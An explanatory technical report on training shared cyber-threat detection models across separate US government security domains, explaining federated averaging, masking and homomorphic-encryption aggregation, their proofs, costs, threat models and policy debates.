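# Federated training of detection models across separate government security domains with encrypted aggregation: what it guarantees and what it does not

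## Separate security domains, detection models and federated training

Federated training trains one machine-learning model on data held in several places, without moving the data. Each place trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes, called an update, to a central server called the aggregator. The aggregator combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it back to each place. Researchers have proposed the method for government computer networks, whose defenders often face the same attackers but keep their activity logs separate. The result would be a shared detection model, trained on logs from several networks, that scores activity on a network or computer as likely benign or likely malicious.

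An update can reveal information about the data it was computed from. Designers therefore add encrypted aggregation, a family of protocols that let the aggregator learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. Some protocols hide each update under random masks that cancel out in the sum; others use homomorphic encryption, which allows addition on numbers that stay encrypted. The protection depends heavily on how many networks take part, and a federation of government networks might have only three or four. There is no known public account of an operational detector trained this way across classification levels.

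### Three networks and their defenders

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a security domain as a domain that implements a security policy and is administered by a single authority. Different security domains in the United States include a civilian agency's network, an unclassified military network and a classified military network.

Each civilian agency is defended day to day by its own security operations centre, the team that watches the logs and responds to alarms. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, oversees this work. It also leads a programme that supplies agencies with monitoring tools, which GAO, Congress's auditor, describes in *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025). The think tank FDD (2026) notes that only CISA can issue binding operational directives, which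 require civilian agencies to fix weaknesses in their networks. *Title 44* of the U.S. Code also allows Homeland Security to hunt for threats in those agencies' systems without asking them first.

The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, has a separate chain of command. Its Cyber Defense Command operates, secures and defends the department's networks, according to *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026). The Cyber Defense Command's commander also directs the Defense Information Systems Agency, according to the military news service DVIDS (2026). Rudd leads both U.S. Cyber Command, the parent of the Cyber Defense Command, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which oversees the security of "national security systems".

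The U.S. Code defines national security systems as those that serve intelligence, cryptology, weapons, the command of forces or other critical military missions, and any that handle information under classification procedures. An unclassified system can therefore qualify if it is used to command troops, though an unclassified payroll system ordinarily does not. The two military networks can have the same defender and still be separate domains, because different policies govern who may log in, what they may store and what may leave.

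### Why the logs stay apart

Classification is the hardest barrier to sharing logs between domains. A log contains the names of users, machines, files and programs, which on a classified network can reveal who works there and what they work on. The log stays at the network's classification level until an authorized person releases it, usually through a cross-domain guard, a device that inspects and filters what passes between two domains.

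The law also treats some systems differently when agencies share information. The U.S. Code lets the head of an agency disclose information to Homeland Security to protect systems from cyber risks, regardless of other laws. This permission does not cover national security systems, or Defense Department and intelligence systems whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on their missions. For all of these, any other restriction on disclosure still applies.

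The law blocks little data sharing between a civilian agency and CISA, and ownership of the data matters more. In its current instruction on logging, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), the White House budget office tells each agency to make its logs available to its own top-level security operations centre. CISA and the FBI receive logs on request after a known or suspected compromise, and where a statute or court order limits access to the data, they must follow the associated procedures. This arrangement suits an investigation but does not create a standing pool of every agency's logs for training a model. In August 2026 CISA added technical detail in a reference architecture, which it also recommends to organisations outside the federal government, as Help Net Security notes in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*.

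Agencies that struggle to keep large volumes of their own logs will also find it hard to send them to someone else. Vought withdrew the 2021 logging rules partly because keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports an audit finding that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline under those rules by December 2023.

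In *A Federated Machine-Learning Paradigm for Scalable Cyber Threat Detection* (2024), published in the NSA's technology journal, Emanuello and Golczynski used logs from a test network set up by the defence research agency DARPA. Five Windows computers produced about 45 million records in three days, or about three million per computer per day. At that rate, an organisation with 10,000 computers would generate 30 billion records a day. Emanuello and Golczynski conclude that bandwidth alone rules out sending enough of this data to one server.

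Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers*, distinguish the same two obstacles in science: rules that forbid sharing data, and datasets too large to move even where the rules allow it. If size is the only obstacle, a government can buy more storage and bandwidth instead of using federated training. Spending doesn't help when the data is classified, and federated training then requires someone to decide whether a model update may leave a network that the logs may not leave.

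### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

Intrusion detection has long relied on signatures, which are hand-written rules that match a known attack, for example by a particular sequence of bytes in network traffic. An attacker can evade such a rule by changing the bytes. Trained models may be more flexible, and there are two main kinds.

A classifier learns from labelled examples. Analysts mark past activity as benign or malicious, perhaps with the type of attack, and the model learns to assign new activity to one of those classes. Its output can therefore identify the kind of activity it has detected. But experts must spend time labelling the examples, and the classifier may do badly on an attack unlike any in the training data.

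An anomaly detector learns from normal activity and flags whatever departs from it, so it needs no examples of attacks. Emanuello and Golczynski prefer this approach because threats keep changing, and normal activity varies so much between networks that a fixed labelled dataset would be of little use. Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and tries to rebuild it. Each log record has 27 fields, such as user name, network address and file path. The model turns each field into eight numbers, compresses the resulting 216 numbers to eight, expands those back to 216 and uses them to predict the value of each field. The lower the probability it assigns to the true values, the higher the record's anomaly score. A model that has seen only ordinary office work should rebuild such work well and an intruder's commands badly.

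Federated training could enable a classifier in one domain to detect attacks that only another domain has seen and labelled. It would give an anomaly detector a broader picture of what is normal. Emanuello and Golczynski give the example of someone who rarely uses Microsoft Excel. A detector trained only on that person's computer may raise an alarm when the person opens a spreadsheet, whereas one trained across many computers has had many examples of people opening spreadsheets in its training data.

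However, because it learns from a broader range of data, a shared anomaly detector will miss some activity that analysts in a particular domain would want flagged. Remote administration, for example, may be routine on a civilian agency's network and alarming on a classified one, and a model that has learned the civilian pattern could treat it as normal on both.

### False alarms

A detector's usefulness to analysts depends mostly on its false alarms, because attacks are rare among ordinary events. Suppose a network records a million events a day and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones, or about 1,000. At five minutes each, checking these false alerts takes about 83 hours, roughly a full working day for ten analysts. If ten of the million events were malicious and the detector caught every one, about 1% of the alerts would be real.

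Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% leaves 100 false alerts, so one alert in eleven is real, and a small team can handle that workload. Overall accuracy barely reflects this improvement. The detector with 1,000 false alerts classifies 99.9% of events correctly, while a useless one that never raises an alarm classifies 99.999% correctly. Emanuello and Golczynski reject accuracy as a measure for this reason and report precision, the share of alerts that are real.

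Emanuello and Golczynski counted a record as anomalous if its score exceeded the 99.9th percentile of scores for benign activity (a caption in the article gives the 99.5th). With the stricter figure, about one benign record in a thousand exceeds the threshold by definition, or about 3,000 a day on a single computer that generates three million records. They grouped the records by hour and looked for hours in which the share of high scores rose well above its expected level, rather than proposing that analysts look at each record. Even so, two of the spikes coincided with bursts from a built-in Windows administration service. They treated these spikes as harmless, but somebody in an operations centre would have had to investigate them to find that out.

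### One round of federated averaging

The standard way to combine updates is federated averaging. Withanage, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Forensics*, a design study for police agencies, credit it to a 2017 paper by McMahan and colleagues. A participant, in what follows, is a domain that trains on its own data and contributes updates. One round goes like this:

1. The aggregator sends the current model to every participant.
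2. Each participant trains its copy on its own logs for an agreed number of steps, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.
3. Each participant sends its new weights to the aggregator.
4. The aggregator averages them in proportion to how much data each participant used, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

As a formula, with $w_k$ for the weights from participant $k$, $n_k$ for the number of records it trained on and $n$ for the total across all participants:

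$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Participants can instead send the change in each weight, and the aggregator then adds the average change to the old model. The result is the same because the shares $n_k/n$ add up to one.

Local training might change a single coordinate, meaning one weight in the model, by 4 at the civilian agency, 7 on the unclassified military network and 1 on the classified network, measured in some small unit. The sum is 12 and the equal-weight average is 4, so a weight of 10 before the round becomes 14. A real update contains such a number for every weight, and Emanuello and Golczynski's fairly small detector has 185,189 weights.

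Equal weights keep the arithmetic simple, but the formula weights each network by the number of records it holds. If the three networks held 60%, 30% and 10% of the records, in the same order, the average change would be 4.6. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, the site with the most data had about 58% of the training samples and the site with the least had about 2%. Under the formula, the smallest site would hardly affect the model, and the same could happen to a classified network with little activity.

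Participants can also exchange data about the model more often. In the version that Emanuello and Golczynski used, each server computes gradients (the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error) on one small batch of records and sends them immediately. With 24 million records per server and batches of 512, a single pass through the data takes nearly 47,000 exchanges. Network connections of up to 10 gigabits per second were too slow, so the researchers moved to machines with a guaranteed 50 gigabits per second. Traffic that heavy seems implausible across a guarded boundary between security domains. Federated averaging does much more training locally between exchanges. Li and colleagues ran eight rounds, with about 40 minutes of local training in each.

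Before any of this, the participants must agree on how to turn logs into numbers. Emanuello and Golczynski built a common vocabulary of 10,667 terms from the logs of all five computers, using fields that included user names and shortened network addresses. That is unremarkable inside one organisation, but separate security domains could not simply copy the procedure, because each could see from the finished list what appears in the others' logs.

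### A few institutions or millions of phones

Much of the method was developed for consumer devices, where a company trains a model on millions of phones. This is called the cross-device setting. Li and colleagues describe its participants as numerous, often only intermittently available, and each holding little data. The cross-silo setting involves a modest number of organisations, each with large datasets and substantial computing power, which are expected to stay for the whole of training. Withanage and colleagues place work between agencies in the cross-silo setting, and the three networks clearly belong there too.

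This makes federated training easier in some respects. Li and colleagues trained a language model on chemistry tasks across four US Department of Energy supercomputers with different hardware and separate security policies, and the shared model's error measure fell from 1.39 to 0.37 over eight rounds. This is good evidence that a handful of government sites can run federated averaging together, but not that the method works for detection or across classification levels.

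Having few domains also causes problems. In an equal-weight average, one domain among three supplies a third of the result and its update is mixed with only two others, whereas one phone among a million has almost no effect and its update is hard to single out. The same domains also take part in round after round, so anyone watching can gradually learn about each one.

Separate security domains also lack a common operator, almost by definition, whereas a phone company runs the aggregator and writes the software on the phones. CISA's authority does not extend to military and national security systems, and the Cyber Defense Command is responsible for the military's own networks. The aggregator's operator is therefore likely to be one of the participants, or an agency that some of them have no duty to obey.

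### Who might attack the system

Four kinds of adversary could take an interest in such a federation.

| Adversary | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper on the connections | Any traffic that travels without encryption | Nothing, as long as they only listen |
| Aggregator | Every update, or only the sum under encrypted aggregation; each new model | The model it sends out and the result it announces |
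| Fellow participant | Its own update and each new shared model | Its own update and, through it, the shared model |
| Later user of the model | The finished model, or only its verdicts | Nothing in training, but they can search for attacks that the model misses |

An honest-but-curious aggregator follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it sees. A tampering aggregator changes the model it sends out, or the result it announces, to help an attack. A security proof that assumes an honest-but-curious aggregator does not automatically hold if the aggregator tampers.

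The fellow participant could be a disloyal agency or an intruder in a loyal agency's network. Such an intruder may be able to alter the network's updates, or simply generate activity that ends up in its training logs. The later user could be an analyst authorized to use the model or a thief with a stolen copy. Since every participant receives the model, the difficulty of stealing it depends on the least protected network. Adversaries can also collude, as when an aggregator and one participant share information about the other two participants.

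The table covers two separate questions, who learns what and who can change what. On the first, Withanage and colleagues argue that designers should decide for each layer which protection they owe to whom, because an aggregator with a lawful claim to the underlying data poses a different problem from one without. By that reasoning, it matters a great deal to hide the classified network's update from CISA, while hiding a civilian agency's update achieves fairly little, given the access CISA already has.

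Withanage and colleagues note that federated averaging assumes honest participants and that a single manipulated update can distort the shared model. If the classified network's update in the example were 31 instead of 1, the average would rise from 4 to 14. Encrypted aggregation can keep the aggregator from learning which domain sent the 31, but it does not by itself stop a domain from sending it.

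## How encrypted aggregation works and what is proved about it

The usual way to protect a message is to encrypt the connection it travels over. This prevents an eavesdropper on the line from reading the message, but the server at the far end decrypts it. If three domains protect their updates this way, the aggregator still sees every update.

*Post-Quantum Federated Learning* (Nayak, Thiyagarajan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared threat detector in which participants encrypt and sign their gradients, and a "semi-trusted aggregator" decrypts each one before adding them up. Nayak and colleagues call this step "secure aggregation", the usual research name for encrypted aggregation, although their aggregator can read every update. They also suggest adding homomorphic encryption, which would prevent the aggregator from doing so.

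Encrypted aggregation hides the updates from the aggregator itself, mostly through either cancelling masks or homomorphic encryption.

### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known masking protocol, developed mainly at Google for training models on phones. It works the same way for three government networks.

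The three domains agree to calculate modulo 100, which means that they keep only the last two digits of any result, like a counter that goes from 99 back to 0. Each pair of domains then agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 99, called a mask. One member of the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose the masks are 30 for the civilian agency and the unclassified military network, 55 for the civilian agency and the classified network, and 20 for the two military networks. For the single weight in the earlier example, which changed by 4, 7 and 1, the domains send these numbers:

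| Domain | Change | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency | 4 | + 30 + 55 | 89 |
| Unclassified military network | 7 | − 30 + 20 | −3, which becomes 97 |
| Classified military network | 1 | − 55 − 20 | −74, which becomes 26 |

The aggregator adds 89, 97 and 26 to get 212 and keeps the last two digits, 12. That is the true sum, because every mask is added once and subtracted once.

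The aggregator learns only that the changes add up to 12. Changes of 12, 0 and 0 with masks of 30, 47 and 27 would have produced the same messages. For any three changes that add up to 12, exactly 100 of the million possible combinations of masks lead to 89, 97 and 26, so the aggregator has no reason to prefer one set of changes over another. This requires calculating modulo 100. In ordinary arithmetic the civilian agency might send 202, and since its two masks can't add up to more than 198, the aggregator would know that its change was at least 4.

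Real updates contain fractions and negative numbers. Participants scale and round the values to whole numbers, use the upper half of the range for negative ones, and choose a modulus large enough that the true sum cannot wrap around. For a weighted average, each domain can multiply its update by its number of records before masking it.

Each weight also needs its own mask, and exchanging hundreds of thousands of masks would be wasteful. Each pair of domains instead agrees on a short seed, and both expand it with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers. They establish the seed with Diffie–Hellman key agreement. One domain picks a secret number $x$ and publishes $g^x$, and the other picks a secret number $y$ and publishes $g^y$, in a mathematical group where nobody knows a practical way to compute $x$ from $g^x$. Both domains can compute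 $g^{xy}$ and derive the seed from it. The aggregator passes on the published values but can't compute the seed.

### When a domain drops out

If the classified network's message never arrives, the aggregator has only 89 and 97, which add up to 86 modulo 100, while the two remaining changes add up to 11. The difference of 75 is the sum of the masks 55 and 20, which the classified network should have subtracted. The other two domains could reveal those masks, but if one of them dropped out before doing so, the aggregator would need another way to recover its mask.

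Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with secret sharing. Before anyone sends an update, each participant splits its masking key into shares and gives one to every participant. Any $t$ shares, where $t$ is the threshold, are enough to rebuild the key, while $t-1$ shares reveal nothing about it.

With a threshold of two, the shares are points on a straight line. To share the secret 42, a participant could choose a random slope, such as 30, and calculate modulo 101. The line starts at 42 at position 0, and the shares are its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 72, 1 and 31. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single share is consistent with every possible secret. Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines. Participants encrypt the shares for one another, so the aggregator can deliver them without reading them.

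When the classified network drops out, the other two send the aggregator their shares of that network's key. The aggregator rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks 55 and 20, and subtracts their sum, 75, from 86 to get 11. *LightSecAgg* (2021) works through the same case, with three users, a threshold of two and one dropout.

This repair is dangerous if the missing message was only late. Suppose the classified network's 26 arrives after the aggregator has recovered the masks. The aggregator can add 75 to 26 and get 101, which wraps around to 1, the classified network's exact change. A dishonest aggregator could do the same by falsely claiming that the message never came. Late messages seem quite likely between security domains, because a cross-domain guard or a human reviewer may delay an update.

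Each participant therefore also adds a private mask and shares the mask's seed in the same way. If the classified network's private mask is 40, it sends 66 instead of 26, and adding 75 gives 41, which is useless to anyone who doesn't know the 40. At the end of the round, the aggregator can ask for shares of a participant's pairwise masking key if the participant dropped out, or shares of its private mask's seed if its update arrived. Honest participants never reveal shares of both for the same participant.

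A dishonest aggregator might still tell some participants that the classified network has dropped out and others that it hasn't, and so collect both kinds of share. To prevent this, each participant signs the list of survivors it received and continues only if at least $t$ participants have signed the same list. Honest participants sign one list, while participants that collude with the aggregator can sign two. With $n$ participants and $c$ colluders, two rival lists can both reach $t$ signatures only if $n + c$ is at least $2t$. The protocol is therefore safe from this trick if $2t$ is greater than $n + c$. For small federations the rule gives these values:

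| Participants | Colluding with the aggregator | Lowest safe threshold | Dropouts allowed | Fewest honest updates in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Three domains can guard against a colluding member or cope with a dropout, but not both. A fourth domain makes both possible.

### Adding numbers that stay encrypted

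With additively homomorphic encryption, the aggregator receives encryptions of 4, 7 and 1 and turns them into an encryption of 12. Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026), in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, compare two widely used schemes for this purpose, BFV and CKKS. In the simplest version, a participant with a secret key $s$ encrypts a number $m$ by choosing a random value $a$ and a small random error $e$, and sends the pair

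$$c_0 = -a s + e + \Delta m, \qquad c_1 = a$$

where $\Delta$ is a large scaling factor that everyone knows. Whoever holds the key computes $c_0 + c_1 s$. The terms with $a$ cancel, leaving $\Delta m + e$. In practice these symbols stand for long polynomials, so one encrypted message can hold thousands of weights. The small error provides the security. Without it, a few known messages would be enough to calculate the key, while with it an attacker faces a problem called ring learning with errors, or Ring-LWE, which cryptographers believe to be hard.

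Adding encrypted messages also adds their errors. Suppose three messages sum to 12, the scaling factor is 100, and the errors are 2, −1 and 3. Decrypting the sum gives 1,204. BFV divides this by 100 and rounds to exactly 12, while CKKS divides without rounding and returns 12.04, which is accurate enough for training a model.

If the aggregator alone holds the decryption key, it can decrypt each update before adding them together, so the encryption protects nobody from the aggregator. Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning*, keep the key from the aggregator but give the same one to every participant, and must assume that no participant colludes with the aggregator. If an intruder in the civilian agency's network stole that key and passed it to the aggregator, the aggregator could read the classified network's updates.

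In a multiparty scheme, nobody holds the whole key. Each participant creates its own secret key, and the key that decrypts the sum is the total of these keys, $s = s_1 + s_2 + s_3$. The participants derive a joint public key for encryption. To decrypt, each one multiplies its own key by $c_1$, adds some noise and sends the result. These replies add up to $c_1 s$ plus noise, which is what decryption requires. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues prove a protocol of this general type secure even if the aggregator and all but one of the participants pool what they know. A domain that goes offline can delay decryption for everyone, but threshold versions avoid this by letting a large enough group of participants decrypt.

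The participants must also be sure what they are decrypting. If the aggregator sent them the classified network's encrypted update instead of the encrypted sum, their replies would decrypt that update. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues exclude this case by assuming an honest-but-curious aggregator.

Masking reveals the sum of the updates to the aggregator, but homomorphic encryption with a multiparty key lets the participants decrypt the sum among themselves without the aggregator seeing it. This advantage seems particularly useful between security domains, because an agency could run the server without seeing any update or the trained model. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues argue that this suits federations of institutions, where the participants are the ones who need the model.

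### Decrypted results that give away the key

Releasing a decrypted CKKS result without special care can expose the secret key. In the example, the decrypted result is the full 1,204, including the error. Someone who also has the encrypted sum knows every part of the equation $c_0 + c_1 s = 1204$ except the key $s$, and can find it with ordinary linear algebra. If the participants sent this decrypted sum to the aggregator after each round, the aggregator could recover the key and use it to read the individual updates.

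*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) credits the attack to Li and Micciancio in 2021. They also proposed the standard remedy of adding random noise to a decrypted result before releasing it. Later researchers got around this protection when users had set the amount of noise for one calculation and then performed another. In federated averaging the calculation is a fixed sum, so participants can set the noise for that sum and refuse to decrypt anything else.

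They should also refuse to decrypt the same message twice, because an attacker who sees many noisy copies of a result can average out the noise. *HE-OFT* (2026) estimates that this would take about 500,000 repetitions when ten participants decrypt jointly. Training needs only one decryption of each sum.

Exact schemes such as BFV hide the error by rounding, and until recently cryptographers thought this made them safe. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues describe work from 2024 that recovered keys from several major software libraries by provoking occasional decryption failures. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) presents a related attack on CKKS. The attacker submits messages and recovers the key by observing whether the system accepts the decrypted result, without breaking the encryption itself. A federation should therefore avoid showing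 outsiders or the aggregator which messages failed to decrypt.

The noise has to be very large to hide the errors reliably. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues follow a guideline that sets its variance at $2^{128}$ times that of the error, which makes the encrypted messages much longer. Their own protocol mostly avoids this extra length. Each participant encrypts under its own secret key, stores the errors it used, and replaces them with small fresh ones during the joint decryption. The original errors never appear in the result, so they don't need to be hidden. Participants have to store them for only one round.

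### What the proofs establish

The central claim is that the aggregator's view of the protocol reveals nothing about the individual updates beyond what it could work out from their sum. If some participants collude with the aggregator, the group can also use everything those participants know. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, write this as

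$$I\Big(Y_1,\dots,Y_N\,;\;X_1,\dots,X_N \;\Big|\; \sum_i X_i,\; Z_T\Big) = 0$$

Here $X_i$ is participant $i$'s plain update, $Y_i$ is the encrypted or masked version, and $Z_T$ is everything known to the colluding group $T$. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The part after the vertical bar is what the observer already knows. In the example, an aggregator that knows the sum is 12 learns nothing more about who contributed what from the masked values 89, 97 and 26.

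The value is exactly zero only if the masks are truly random. When a program generates them from short seeds, someone with unlimited computing power could try every seed. Homomorphic encryption has the same limitation, since such an attacker could also find the key. The claim for practical systems is therefore that no feasible calculation can extract more than the sum.

Bonawitz and colleagues prove this with a simulator, a hypothetical program that must produce a fake record of the protocol from only the sum and the colluders' own data. They start from a real record and, one step at a time, replace the agreed keys with random ones, the encrypted shares with encrypted zeros, and the generated masks with truly random numbers. The final record depends only on the simulator's inputs. Detecting any of these changes would require breaking one of the underlying methods, such as the key agreement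 or the pseudorandom generator. If those methods are sound, a real record contains no usable information beyond the sum and the colluders' own data.

The proof depends on several conditions:

- **Authentic keys.** The aggregator passes on the public keys, and it could substitute its own. It would then know both of the civilian agency's masks and could subtract 85 from 89 to get 4. To rule this out when the aggregator may cheat, Bonawitz and colleagues require a trusted system that ties each key to its owner. Domains without a common operator first have to agree on one.
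- **Limited collusion.** With masking, the number of colluding participants has to stay within the limit that the threshold sets. With a multiparty key, at least one participant has to remain honest.
- **Enough survivors.** If fewer than $t$ participants remain, the honest ones must stop and the round produces no sum.
- **Fresh masks.** If the civilian agency used the same masks in two rounds and sent 89 and then 92, the aggregator would know that its change had risen by 3.

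The proofs cover input privacy, which means that the calculation reveals only its result, but not output privacy, which concerns how much the result itself reveals. If the civilian agency and the unclassified military network collude with the aggregator, they can subtract their 4 and 7 from the total of 12 and find the classified network's 1, however good the cryptography is. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues call this leakage inherent to computing a sum. Even without collusion, a sum of only three updates may reveal a good deal about the data behind them.

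The proofs also do not show that participants send honest updates. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that a participant could send double its real values, which would be hard to detect. The proofs of input privacy do not guarantee that the aggregator announces the right result either. It could compute 12 and announce 20, and participants would need an additional check to catch it.

The aggregator also usually chooses the model from which participants compute their updates. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) show in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that the aggregator can use this choice to expose a participant's update even if the aggregation protocol is perfect.

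### What it costs

Masking adds little data and computation when there are few participants. By Bonawitz and colleagues' formula, an update for Emanuello and Golczynski's detector, which has 185,189 weights of 16 bits each, would grow from about 370 to 417 kilobytes in a federation of three. Most of the increase comes from the slightly larger numbers needed to hold the sum, and keys and shares add only about 540 bytes. *SecFD-FL* (Rashid, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which applied masking to federated forecasting of demand for electric-car charging, reports about 10 milliseconds of extra work per participant per round with five participants, plus a single exchange of 640 bytes of keys at the start.

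Homomorphic encryption requires more computation and data transfer but is still practical. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues tested updates of about 16 million weights from 32 participants on a single processor thread. One round took 38 seconds with multiparty BFV, 53 seconds with multiparty CKKS and about 6 seconds with their new protocol. The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the 185,189-weight detector should need around half a second with the multiparty schemes and less than a tenth of a second with the new protocol. At the settings they tested, an encrypted update would be about 5.7 megabytes with the multiparty schemes and 1 megabyte with the new protocol. In the supercomputer experiment by Li and colleagues, local training took about 40 minutes per round, so the time added by either approach would be negligible.

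Hybrid schemes were built for weaker devices and make less sense for government data centres, which have enough computing power and bandwidth to do without them. In the scheme that Correia and colleagues tested, participants encrypt their updates with a light conventional cipher and the server converts them into homomorphic form. Compared with using BFV alone, this cut participants' uploads by a factor of more than 2,000 but required about 15,600 times as much server computation per participant. A follow-up, *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), reports about 1,400 seconds of server time per participant, which would be about 70 minutes a round for three domains handled one after another.

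The full version of Bonawitz and colleagues' masking protocol, which protects against a cheating aggregator, needs five exchanges between each participant and the aggregator in every round, while plain federated averaging needs one. If a guard or a reviewer has to approve each message, those exchanges could take far longer than the masking calculations.

### Quantum computers and attacks found by AI

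Bonawitz and colleagues used the standard elliptic curve P-256 for key agreement in their prototype. A sufficiently large quantum computer could recover the secret keys from the public ones. No such machine exists yet, but an adversary can record messages now and decrypt them later. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that officials take this seriously because some data collected today could still do damage in a decade. Updates from a classified network may well be such data.

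Both the encryption of the connections and the key agreement that produces the masks have to be quantum-resistant. Quantum-resistant connections stop eavesdroppers, but the aggregator legitimately receives the public keys and masked updates, and it could store them until a quantum computer is available to break the key agreement.

The obvious replacement is ML-KEM, which NIST standardised for establishing keys. Nayak and colleagues use its predecessor, Kyber, in their threat detector and report 18.7% more delay, but their article still contains what look like drafting instructions to its writers, so the figure deserves little weight. Using ML-KEM would also require changes to the masking protocol. With Diffie–Hellman, two domains can each publish a value and compute the same seed, while with ML-KEM one domain has to send the other an additional message, and the method for recovering from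 dropouts needs adjusting. Three domains form only three pairs, so a federation that small could more simply deliver secret seeds by courier and avoid public-key methods.

BFV and CKKS rest on lattice problems, which cryptographers have widely believed to be safe from quantum computers. That belief weakened somewhat on 30 November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattices based on results from its Claude models. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *KI und Kryptografie*, one of them describes a quantum algorithm that solves variants of Ring-LWE and related problems in quasi-polynomial time, so as the degree of the polynomials increases, the work needed grows far more slowly than cryptographers had assumed. A review group of 21 cryptographers concluded that ML-KEM remains unbroken. Martin reports that the attack would need many times more operations than there are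 atoms in the universe, and that the other three papers support the security of lattice encryption. Anthropic said that the results have no practical consequences for today's systems, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026).

In the long run, the result could matter more for homomorphic encryption than for ML-KEM, because the new algorithm gains its advantage as the polynomial degree grows. ML-KEM uses polynomials of degree 256, while Morona-Mínguez and colleagues use degrees of 2,048 and more. The reassurance about ML-KEM therefore does not necessarily apply to BFV and CKKS, and a government that wants to protect updates for decades should ask for a separate estimate for those schemes.

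Bonawitz and colleagues' prototype uses the cipher AES to generate the masks and encrypt the shares, and AES looks safe. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that an AI model found an attack on AES-128 with only seven of its ten rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than previous attacks. The attack is still impractical, and it does not affect the full cipher.

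The situation is less clear for P-256. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that unreleased models had found further weaknesses. The companies have not named the affected algorithms or said whether an attack requires a quantum computer, but they say NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. The NSA has told owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys in March 2027. Concluding that someone has broken P-256 would be a guess, but a new federation has little reason to rely on the curve.

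## Four views of whether security domains should train together

Encrypted aggregation adds little enough overhead for a handful of government networks to use it, but there are four main views on whether they should train a detector together. Advocates want agencies to start training together, with encryption protecting the updates. Two researchers writing in the NSA's journal would keep federated training inside one organisation until the protection improves. A third group recommends hardware that isolates sensitive computations, which could include the aggregation. A fourth proposal would give an authority at each domain boundary the power to hold back an update.

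Hardly anyone has written specifically about joint training across civilian, military and classified networks. The advocates discuss government agencies in general, including hospitals, and the idea of a boundary authority comes from research on police forces, so applying these arguments here takes some interpretation.

### Data that cannot move can still teach

When an agency can't release its records, other agencies also lose what a model could have learned from those records. Federated training could recover some of that knowledge.

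Filmore makes this case in *Decentralized Defense*, an article in Signal, the magazine of the military communications association AFCEA. Filmore, who heads a consulting firm for health care and government, imagines Homeland Security, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Defense Department building a model that predicts surges of patients, shortages or cyber disruptions. Before a crisis, each would train the model on records of its own past operations, without handing over patient data, classified logistics or internal system activity. Homeland Security and the Defense Department already cooperate on cyber defence and disaster medicine, so Filmore sees a joint model as an extension of existing work.

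Filmore also argues that federated training suits "zero trust", the federal principle that no user or system should be trusted by default. A central store of everyone's records is an attractive target, and an intruder who reaches it gets all of them, whereas one who breaks into a single participant gets only that participant's records. This is a good argument against pooling logs, even where the law allows it.

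The argument is weaker on poisoning, the corruption of the shared model through false data or updates. Filmore cites research showing that one compromised participant can poison a model, but then says federated training has safeguards that detect and isolate such attacks. Plain federated averaging has no such safeguards, and encrypted aggregation makes them harder to add.

*How Federated Learning Helps Agencies Build Smarter AI Models Securely* (2025), from the trade magazine FedTech, makes a more practical case based on three advantages: agencies avoid the cost of moving and storing data centrally, they keep their own privacy and security controls, and the model learns from more varied data. In its main example, more than 70 institutions on six continents trained a shared model to detect brain tumours. According to Intel, which took part, accuracy improved by up to 33% compared with using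 public data.

That result supports the claim that a model can learn from data that stays where it is. But the comparison was with public data, so it mainly shows the value of more and better examples. The result also may not carry over to detection, because brain tumours probably vary less between hospitals than ordinary activity does between networks.

Neither article explains the encryption. FedTech describes participants sending "encrypted updates" to an aggregator that combines them, which could mean encrypted aggregation or just an encrypted connection to a server that decrypts every update. Filmore relies on the records staying where they are held and doesn't discuss encrypting the updates.

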